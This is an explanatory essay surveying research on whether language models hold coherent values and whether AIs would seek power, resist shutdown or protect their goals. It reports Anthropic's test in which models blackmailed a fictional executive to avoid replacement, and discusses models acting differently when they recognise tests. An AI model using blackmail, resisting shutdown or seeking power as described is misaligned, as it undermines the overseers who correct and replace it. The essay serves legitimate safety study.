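In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this structure in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

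Because a model's answers vary, the researchers gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utility of *x* is one point higher than that of *y* and each has a variance of 0.5, the predicted probability is about 84%. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the model's choices and used them to predict others.

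The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes produced a circle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they gave the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

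Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values are alarming. For example, the researchers calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

That figure also depends on fitting the utility of saving *N* people from a country with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. With *a* at 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one. If a model's choices depend only weakly on how many people are saved, *a* is small, so a slight preference between countries can look like a huge difference in the value of a life.

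The study mostly tested models' stated preferences among hypothetical outcomes. In the museum question, too, the model only had to name a painting. A model could state consistent preferences without acting on them, just as a person can rank desserts consistently in a survey without ever going out of their way to get one.

### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' stated preferences can depend heavily on how one asks. They gave five models, again including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Sometimes they reversed the order of the possible responses, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

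They also retested GPT-4o's preferences about lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that for every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. But it consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They argue that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating such answers as 50–50 made the fitted utilities better at predicting its other choices. The utilities also changed little when they translated the questions, relabelled the options, introduced typing errors or placed the questions inside long software logs.

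This is a good reply about option order, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's preferences between countries vanished when it could express no preference. Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright, and they treat the forced choices as more revealing. They may be right, since someone who claims to have no favourites can still keep hiring people from one school. But the forced choices could also reflect a habitual way of breaking ties. Khan and colleagues' retest covers one model and one topic, and it averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities. It casts doubt on the ten-to-one figure but doesn't show that the model's other preferences are meaningless.

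### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the original finding replicates well.

The researchers then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other models compared the two entries without seeing the promises. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from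 chance.

The models could have written better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to the prompt about how much the competition mattered, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to the sponsor, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. The model's own ranking made no detectable difference. The experiment could still have missed preferences that affect something other than writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched which requests they refused and what donation advice they gave.

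Other work also casts doubt on whether models have a single set of values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on 100 "ladders" of statements that vary by degree, where a coherent model's preference should rise with each step. The models did worse than earlier studies would suggest, and whether they reasoned before answering mattered more than their size. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment when answering questionnaires than when playing games.

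### Several rankings in one model

Inconsistent choices need not be random. Suppose an AI has three rankings of its afternoon jobs and uses one of them, chosen at random, each time someone asks:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poem | Tax return | Photographs |
| B | Tax return | Photographs | Poem |
| C | Photographs | Poem | Tax return |

The poem beats the tax return in rankings A and C, the tax return beats the photographs in A and B, and the photographs beat the poem in B and C. So the AI's majority choices go in a circle, even though each ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in the eighteenth century.

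*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether something like this happens in seven open-weight models. The researchers repeatedly asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes was longer-lived. If a model has one ranking with random noise, and it picks X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. The rule is stricter than a ban on circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X), so a model can break it often and still produce very few circles.

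The researchers then estimated how many rankings best accounted for each model's choices. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the car dilemmas required almost five. For Gemma 4 31B, they required one, but jokes required about three. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it comes from training on text by millions of people with incompatible values.

But OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for the populations of American cities, which have nothing to do with values. Some of these rankings may just be different ways of guessing. The estimates near five are also less trustworthy, because the method was less accurate at that number in tests on artificial data.

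### Systematic and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how models fail. If a model has a stable but unintended goal, its errors should keep going in the same direction, whereas the errors of a "hot mess", a model without a stable goal, should vary from one attempt to the next.

Hägele and colleagues split error into a systematic part, the squared bias, and a random part, the variance. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". Suppose two controllers each make four attempts to set a room to 20 degrees. The first sets it to 24, 24, 26 and 26. Its average is 25, so its squared bias is 25 and its variance is 1. The second sets it to 15, 15, 25 and 25. Its average is exactly 20, so it has no bias, and its variance is 25. Their total errors are nearly equal, at 26 and 25, but variance makes up about 4% of the first controller's error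 and all of the second's.

They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally took at least 30 samples per question.

Error-incoherence rose in every setting the researchers tested as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had a mixed effect. In larger Qwen3 models, a smaller share of the errors on easy questions was random, but on the hardest questions that share tended to stay the same or rise, and this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias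 shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the random share of a model's error is a poor measure of danger. By that measure, a model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if most of them are random, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. If a model's squared bias falls from 80 to 4 and its variance from 20 to 6, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 60%, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that for predicting how a superintelligence will fail, he trusts measured trends in the components of error more than thought experiments. A comment on the post, written on behalf of the research team, accepted that some of the writing overstated the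 implications, especially for superintelligence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment on reasoning length doesn't establish that paper's conclusion. Questions that take longer are also harder, so difficulty, rather than reasoning length, might make the errors random. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But a model may reason longer because it is already confused, in which case making it reason longer would not necessarily make it less coherent.

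A more basic problem with applying the result to motives is that varied failures can show that an agent is bad at reaching its goal without showing that it has no goal. A beginner who badly wants to win at chess will lose in a different way every time. The study also used tasks with clear right answers, where the researchers thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, as when a model learns to cheat on tests, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

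The study therefore conflicts with *Utility Engineering* less than it seems. A model could give consistent answers to thousands of questions about kayaks and asteroids but stray from the goal during a long programming task.

### Whether agency appears without anyone building it

Even if today's models lack stable goals, more capable ones might acquire them. In his 2014 book, Bostrom warned that agent-like behaviour could "emerge spontaneously" from powerful search processes. The philosophy paper *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that this can't happen in a specialised system.

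The paper uses "desire" without implying any feeling, and calls a desire productive if it can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it can lead to new desires as the rabbit finds new food. AlphaZero, a chess program, desires only to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. That can produce a desire to advance a pawn, but not one to persuade someone to play. An agent can derive new desires only from those it already has, whereas the world can correct its beliefs. However good AlphaZero gets at chess, it will never want paperclips unless something outside it, such as a programmer or natural selection, changes what it wants. The paper also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks developers are unlikely to build general agency deliberately.

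Hägele and colleagues similarly argue that making an AI into an optimiser takes considerable effort. Their reasons are that a language model produces text without optimising anything before reward training, and that systems that optimise one fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems.

Developers, however, are making that effort. In early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described a push towards more agentic systems, and companies now train models to carry out long tasks without supervision. Reward training is the kind of outside influence the philosophy paper allows for. A model trained to finish whatever job a user gives it has something much closer to the rabbit's hunger than to AlphaZero's interest in a chessboard. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their models more consistent, because an agent that loses track of its goal halfway through a job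 is less useful. Some methods already help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They note that averaging is harder with actions in the world, which an agent often can't undo.

The paper does leave open that someone could build a general agent by accident. Its example is a machine whose only desire is to make pig iron. The machine seems specialised because it knows so little, until it learns that there is ore under people's houses. The paper considers this unlikely but doesn't argue the point in detail. Such an accident seems more likely with language models, which learn about houses and ore before anyone gives them a job.

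### What having no single motive would mean

A superintelligence might have no single motive, human or alien. It might pursue different goals in different circumstances, as in the if-else mixtures that Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought likely. It might pursue each task steadily but have no goals once the task is over. Or there might be no goal that explains much of what it does.

This makes a system's behaviour harder to predict from a final goal, though it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. A system that can't stick to one aim for long would also probably be bad at carrying out a secret plan to seize power. Hägele and colleagues expect such a system's failures to look more like industrial accidents.

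A model without stable goals would not necessarily be safe. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives only one response, which may come from a preference ranking hidden by the model's average preferences. Developers could therefore test a model thousands of times, find its average preferences acceptable and still miss a ranking that determines its behavior in a rare situation. Even if a goal lasts only as long as a job, a very capable system pursuing it could do serious harm if the job takes a week.

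## Motives that follow from almost any goal

Even if an AI's goal lasts only as long as one job, the AI may need certain things to finish it. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online page for *If Anyone Builds It*, compares AIs with drivers, who are going to many different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Someone who didn't know a driver's destination could still predict the stop.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Most of the later dispute is about whether this conclusion follows.

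### Reasons and drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. He used the term "basic AI drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom credits him with the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower sometimes resists. People can pursue a goal without such an urge, as when they file their tax returns to avoid trouble.

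An AI that objects to a planned shutdown, or asks for far more computing power than its job seems to need, could therefore look frightened or greedy without being either. An AI with only an instrumental reason to keep running should lose that reason once it believes that another system will pursue its goal equally well, whereas a person who is afraid of dying will not feel much better if a colleague promises to finish their work.

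### Four useful means and their limits

Suppose an AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will calculate more of them if it is still running tomorrow, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. This reason depends on the goal extending into the future. It also need not attach to any particular machine. Bostrom points out that software agents could copy themselves exactly, swap memories and redesign their personalities, so what matters to such an agent is that something goes on pursuing the goal. (This gives it a reason to protect the goal itself from change.)

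Cognitive enhancement and better information are useful because both lead to better decisions. In standard models, the value of a piece of information is the result an agent can expect with it minus the result it can expect without it. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the information would not change any decision. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own, and thinking takes time and storage. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. An agent also doesn't need to remove every flaw in its reasoning. Inconsistent probabilities let a clever bookmaker exploit someone, for example, but they do little harm to a person who never bets. Bostrom expects an agent to have a very strong reason to improve itself mainly when its goals are fairly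 unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, but which technology counts as better depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made cloth more efficiently, yet the handloom weavers who opposed them may have been right that the looms would harm their interests. Even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it had no use for it, or if it feared what others would do with it if the superintelligence lost power.

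Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with mature technology could use matter and energy to pursue almost any goal, for example by building computers, backups or defences. People often accumulate wealth to gain status, but an AI could have these other reasons to want resources even though it might have nobody to impress. Self-replicating space probes would let it acquire distant resources with very little effort, because one successful launch could start the whole process. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use material from elsewhere to protect it. Caring less about the distant future would not obviously stop the expansion either. If an agent gives half as much weight to anything a century away, it halves the weight of both the benefits of a probe launched then and the resources used to launch it.

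These reasons are weaker for an agent that cannot easily gather or use resources, or whose rivals have already claimed them. Bostrom also says that competition between superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. His warning is mostly about an agent that has no serious opposition. If such an agent's goal were to calculate digits of pi, it might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits, and act against them once it expected to get more digits without them.

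### Thirty-two paperclips

Giving the AI a modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom considers an AI that wants only 32 paperclips and has already made them. If it maximises expected utility, it may still want more resources, because it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0, and that there is a 1% chance that something is wrong. Each check finds and fixes 90% of any remaining errors. The first check reduces the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, which raises expected utility by 0.009. The second adds 0.0009, and each later check adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the gain never reaches zero. If checking has no downside and the AI has no better use for its time, it will always prefer another check to stopping, and it can always use more equipment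 to carry one out.

Now suppose that each check lowers the AI's utility by 0.0001. The first two checks are still worthwhile, but the third would lose more utility than it gains, so the AI stops after two. If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, the AI stops after five, so even a tiny penalty is enough to prevent endless checking.

However, the downside has to matter to the AI. Using electricity that people need for their homes harms them, but an AI that cares only about its paperclips loses nothing by it. A risk of bending a clip during inspection would count, because it affects the goal. So would a term in the AI's utility function that penalised resource use, if its designers could write one without a loophole. The example also depends on the AI being a strict maximiser. An AI that was satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success would stop after a single check.

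### Counting outcomes

The more formal arguments for instrumental convergence start by assuming that we don't know what an AI wants. Suppose that it can reach four outcomes, one by shutting down and three by staying on, and that it can choose freely among the three if it stays on. To represent our ignorance, we treat the values of the four outcomes as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that the best is one of the three and the AI will prefer to stay on.

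The draws don't have to be independent. Any four different values, say 3, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in only six of them, so the AI has a reason to stay on in the other 18.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends this kind of count to environments where an agent moves through a series of states. Each state has a reward, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The paper defines the power of a state *s* as ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)], where *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only future rewards, which the agent can still influence, and the fraction converts the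 total to an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, because it is stuck with whatever reward that state happens to have. An agent that can settle permanently in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, if the options following one action include a relabelled copy of the options following another, the action with more options is optimal under at least as many redistributions of the rewards as the other action. When only the long-run average reward matters, most redistributions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping from the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. Seeking "power" in this sense means keeping options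 open, which can be harmless. The same reasoning suggests that a robot will tend not to break a vase immediately, because it can't later choose to have it whole.

The theorems concern perfectly optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. They also acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards instead of choosing them at random.

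### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have drawn far too much from such results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument for disaster needs the third claim, but its defenders often establish only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

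An AI could have slightly wrong goals without being ruthless. If it placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea, it would be misaligned, but not in a way that should frighten anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a similar point about nation states, which may seek power without wanting to destroy their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of the people who live there.

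Thorstad attacks the theorems with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can't leave. Replacing shutdown with 100 such states in the four-outcome example gives 103 outcomes, and the best one lies in Dreamland with probability 100/103, or about 97%. By the same counting argument, most AIs should now want to enter Dreamland. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it is wrong because a clever AI would see that the 100 states are much the same, then we can't just count states, and the original argument that most AIs would avoid shutdown also fails.

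A defender of the counting argument could reply that the states differ in importance. Most goals people give AIs concern the outside world, which an AI can affect in many ways by staying on but not by changing how many sheep it has counted. This seems a good reason to expect AIs with such goals to avoid shutdown. But it relies on an assumption about what AIs will want, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

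Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by reassigning its values to different actions. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Listing more crimes he might commit against her would increase the number of ways to assign the values that make him a criminal, but it wouldn't make him any more dangerous. Likewise, training does not pick an AI's values at random.

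This is correct, so the question is again how well training works. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem, but a model's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what it will do, as the experiments on stated preferences and the excuse about the shiv suggest.

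### What survives when desires are random

Other critics grant that an AI's desires might be random and ask what would follow. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. He gives himself as an example: being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her mind or hoarding resources would delay the milk.

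Gallow shows that, in a one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. In the four-outcome example, the probability that the AI would prefer staying on was 3/4 because it could then choose among three outcomes. If chance chose for it, the probability would fall to 1/2. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later.

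He finds two other biases: Sia will tend to preserve her desires and to leave less to chance. To see why she would avoid chance, suppose she has three options. One guarantees a single outcome, and each of the other two leads to one of two further outcomes, decided by a fair coin toss. The value of every outcome is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The value of a coin-toss option is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it is less likely to be extreme. The guaranteed option is therefore the most likely to be the best of the three, at about 37% against about 32% for each of the others, and also the most likely to be the worst.

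Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Keeping choices open may overlap with some of these, but it differs from them. Thorstad notes Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could reduce an AI's options, since it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a randomly selected agent is more likely to choose the first position. If that position also extends what the agent can do in every direction, an agent that cares about outcomes at all is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

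This supports several of Bostrom's examples. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, whereas one that survives could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and has other options as well. Free information can't make an agent worse off, because the agent can always ignore it. Resources that help with any goal would also increase power, though Tarsney admits that this idealises quite a lot.

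Most real choices involve giving something up, and then it is often unclear which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the others equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth will prefer the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, to the second, where its chance is at most 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can predict the more likely choice in every such case unless we know something about what the agent wants.

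| Means | Turner and colleagues | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Yes, for most reward functions | No general bias | Yes, if it costs nothing |
| Keeping options open | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent gives up no option it had |
| Resources | Conjecture only | No general bias | Yes, if they help with any goal |
| Information and cognitive enhancement | Not covered | No general bias | Yes, if free |
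| Better technology | Not covered | No general bias | Not covered |
| Keeping the same final goal | Not covered | Yes | Assumed |
| Leaving less to chance | Not covered | Yes | Not covered |

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they appear to in the table, because Tarsney's positive results mostly concern gains that require no sacrifice, while Gallow asks what an agent would choose when it might have to give something up. As in the paperclip example, a lot depends on the size of the sacrifice. Tarsney thinks this will matter least to an agent with a good chance of *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost any agent would be tempted by that, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt required a very large sacrifice. The thesis would be much less informative in a world where many agents of similar strength keep one another in check.

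One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. People and AIs that want different things will not be so accommodating. Tarsney also allows that an AI might dislike seeking power and refuse to do it even when it would help, and he doesn't claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals.

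Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic objection that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence.

### An AI that wants to be shut down

Bostrom's thesis covers "almost" any goal, and the clearest exception is the goal of being shut down. Gallow mentions an agent that has no reason to preserve itself because it wants only to end its own existence and can do so immediately.

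Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024) that developers might deliberately build an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. The developers would make shutdown depend on the AI doing something useful. If it became able to escape their control, it would presumably use that ability to shut itself down instead of taking over the world. The developers would lose the system but learn that it had acquired a dangerous capability.

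An AI that wants to be shut down would still have some of the usual instrumental motives. If it can get shut down only by finishing a job, it has a reason to keep running until the job is done. It might also find that the quickest way to get switched off is to alarm people, a problem Goldstein and Robinson recognise. An AI that wanted to stay off permanently could have a reason to interfere with anyone who might restart it. Developers would therefore have to specify the goal carefully, and they would still have to train a system that has it. But the proposal shows that a capable agent need not resist shutdown.

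### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested how 16 models from several developers behaved when their goals or their continued operation were under threat. In the best-known test, a model managed the email of a fictional company and had instructions to pursue a goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested that it use this information. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

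When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, the blackmail almost entirely stopped, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But models also resorted to blackmail when the emails said that the replacement would share their goal. An agent that wanted to survive only to achieve its goal should have had no reason to resist such a replacement. Perhaps the models doubted the assurance. Or perhaps they had learned from human writing how a character behaves when somebody plans to get rid of it, in which case the behaviour looks more like an imitation of fear than a means to a goal.

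Many people objected that the scenario was contrived, because it presented the model with a secret, a deadline and a threat, and left it few options besides blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. To test whether Claude Opus 4 was merely playing along, Anthropic also asked it to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognised the scenario as fiction, though a model's statements about what it believes may not be reliable.

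Anthropic reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards no longer resorted to blackmail in this test. Training may have improved their motives, or they may have recognized the test, since newer models are better at noticing tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an artificial situation, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some of their other tests. Incidents that affect real targets, like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, are harder to dismiss as contrived, but they have no control condition.

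## Whether a superintelligence would revise its goals

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to protect its final goals from change, including changes it could make itself. He calls this goal-content integrity. His reason is that if an agent rewrote its goal, nothing would be pursuing the old one afterwards. The result would be much the same as replacing the agent with a system that had a different goal, which is what the models in Anthropic's blackmail test faced.

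### Why an agent would keep its goals

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would not deliberately abandon its goals, and he compared it to a friend. Someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you is not really your friend, because caring about someone includes wanting to go on caring. More generally, an agent judges its options by the goals it has when it chooses. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips can either make 1,000 of them or rewrite itself to want staples and then make 5,000 staples. It would prefer the staples after the rewrite, but it chooses while it still wants paperclips, so it values the first option at 1,000 and the second at 0.

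Bostrom found this reassuring, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly will at least not deliberately stop being friendly. By the same reasoning, an AI with a disastrous goal will keep that goal too. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), people usually conclude that making such an agent friendly requires working out how to express friendliness as a utility function.

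In 2012, Bostrom added that the argument covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns. He also described four situations in which an agent might deliberately change even a final goal.

The first is social signalling. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, as the AI does in Miller and colleagues' game with Alice.

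Other agents may also have preferences about an agent's goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip machine in the hands of a more powerful AI that can read its code and wants to preserve ecosystems. If the machine refuses to adopt the same goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine agrees, because that way there will be more paperclips. (Häggström notes that this may not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.)

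An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Finally, an agent might delete part of a goal if the memory storing it would be more useful for something else. Suppose a paperclip AI's utility function includes a long clause about clips made of a rare alloy. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the clause will ever matter, and the AI would then make 500 fewer clips without it, the clause is worth 0.05 clips on average. If the AI could use the memory to make one more clip, it should delete the clause.

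In all four situations, the change serves the agent's present goals, so the exceptions follow from Bostrom's argument. They also give us little reason to expect the new goal to be wiser than the old one.

Humans seem less protective of their goals. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have a child, expecting to value it for its own sake later. Perhaps they already have a deeper goal that parenthood serves, such as becoming someone who cares about another person. But in 2003 he conceded that humans have so many competing drives and ideals that we may not have a top goal, in which case his argument might not apply to us. It applies to a superintelligence with explicit goals, one of them clearly at the top, and he considered this a good reason to build a superintelligence that way.

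Developers have not built today's language models that way, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to them. If a model pursued one goal when it expected to be graded and another when it didn't, it might protect neither, or it might protect whichever goal was active when it got the chance to rewrite itself.

### Goals that need interpreting

Even a machine with an explicit goal may have to work out what the goal means. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that ethics can influence how it does so. A programmer can't settle every question about paperclips in advance, such as whether a clip still counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. If a clip must have some chance of holding paper, the machine has a reason to spare both paper and people.

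So the machine has to learn its final goal, which looks impossible because learning means correcting mistakes by some standard. If the machine corrects its goal by a standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Yet people do seem to learn final goals. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and cheer over money, we think he has gained a better goal. It is hard to explain this as Scrooge finding a better way to get the happiness he always wanted, because "happiness" is too vague to have told him what to do.

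Petersen's solution draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making a vague aim more precise. The reasoner looks for the version that best fits its other aims and its beliefs about the world. Petersen thinks this standard of coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself, but it still rules out some goals. A machine whose goal both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres will have to revise that goal.

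Petersen points out that a proposal Bostrom favours for teaching values to an AI works in much this way. The AI considers many possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance that only usable clips count and a 30% chance that anything clip-shaped does. Turning an office and its staff into 1,000 useless clips has an expected value of 300, while leaving them alone and making 600 usable clips has a value of 600. The staff are therefore safe unless the AI could get more than 2,000 useless clips out of the office. Somebody must also supply the criterion for which utility function is right, and Petersen admits that this pushes most of the problem back a step.

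Petersen allows that a programmer might avoid this by specifying the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) replies that even technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had told us to collect phlogiston, which people then believed was a substance given off by burning things. We could take him literally and fail, or guess what he would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry. Totschnig compares this to the long debate about how to interpret an old constitution.

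Taylor makes a similar point about meaning, and Bostrom accepts that such an agent may need to translate its goal into new terms. But the agent would translate the goal in order to preserve it. A machine that reinterpreted "paperclip" after a revolution in physics might act in ways nobody had foreseen without deciding that paperclips were not worth wanting.

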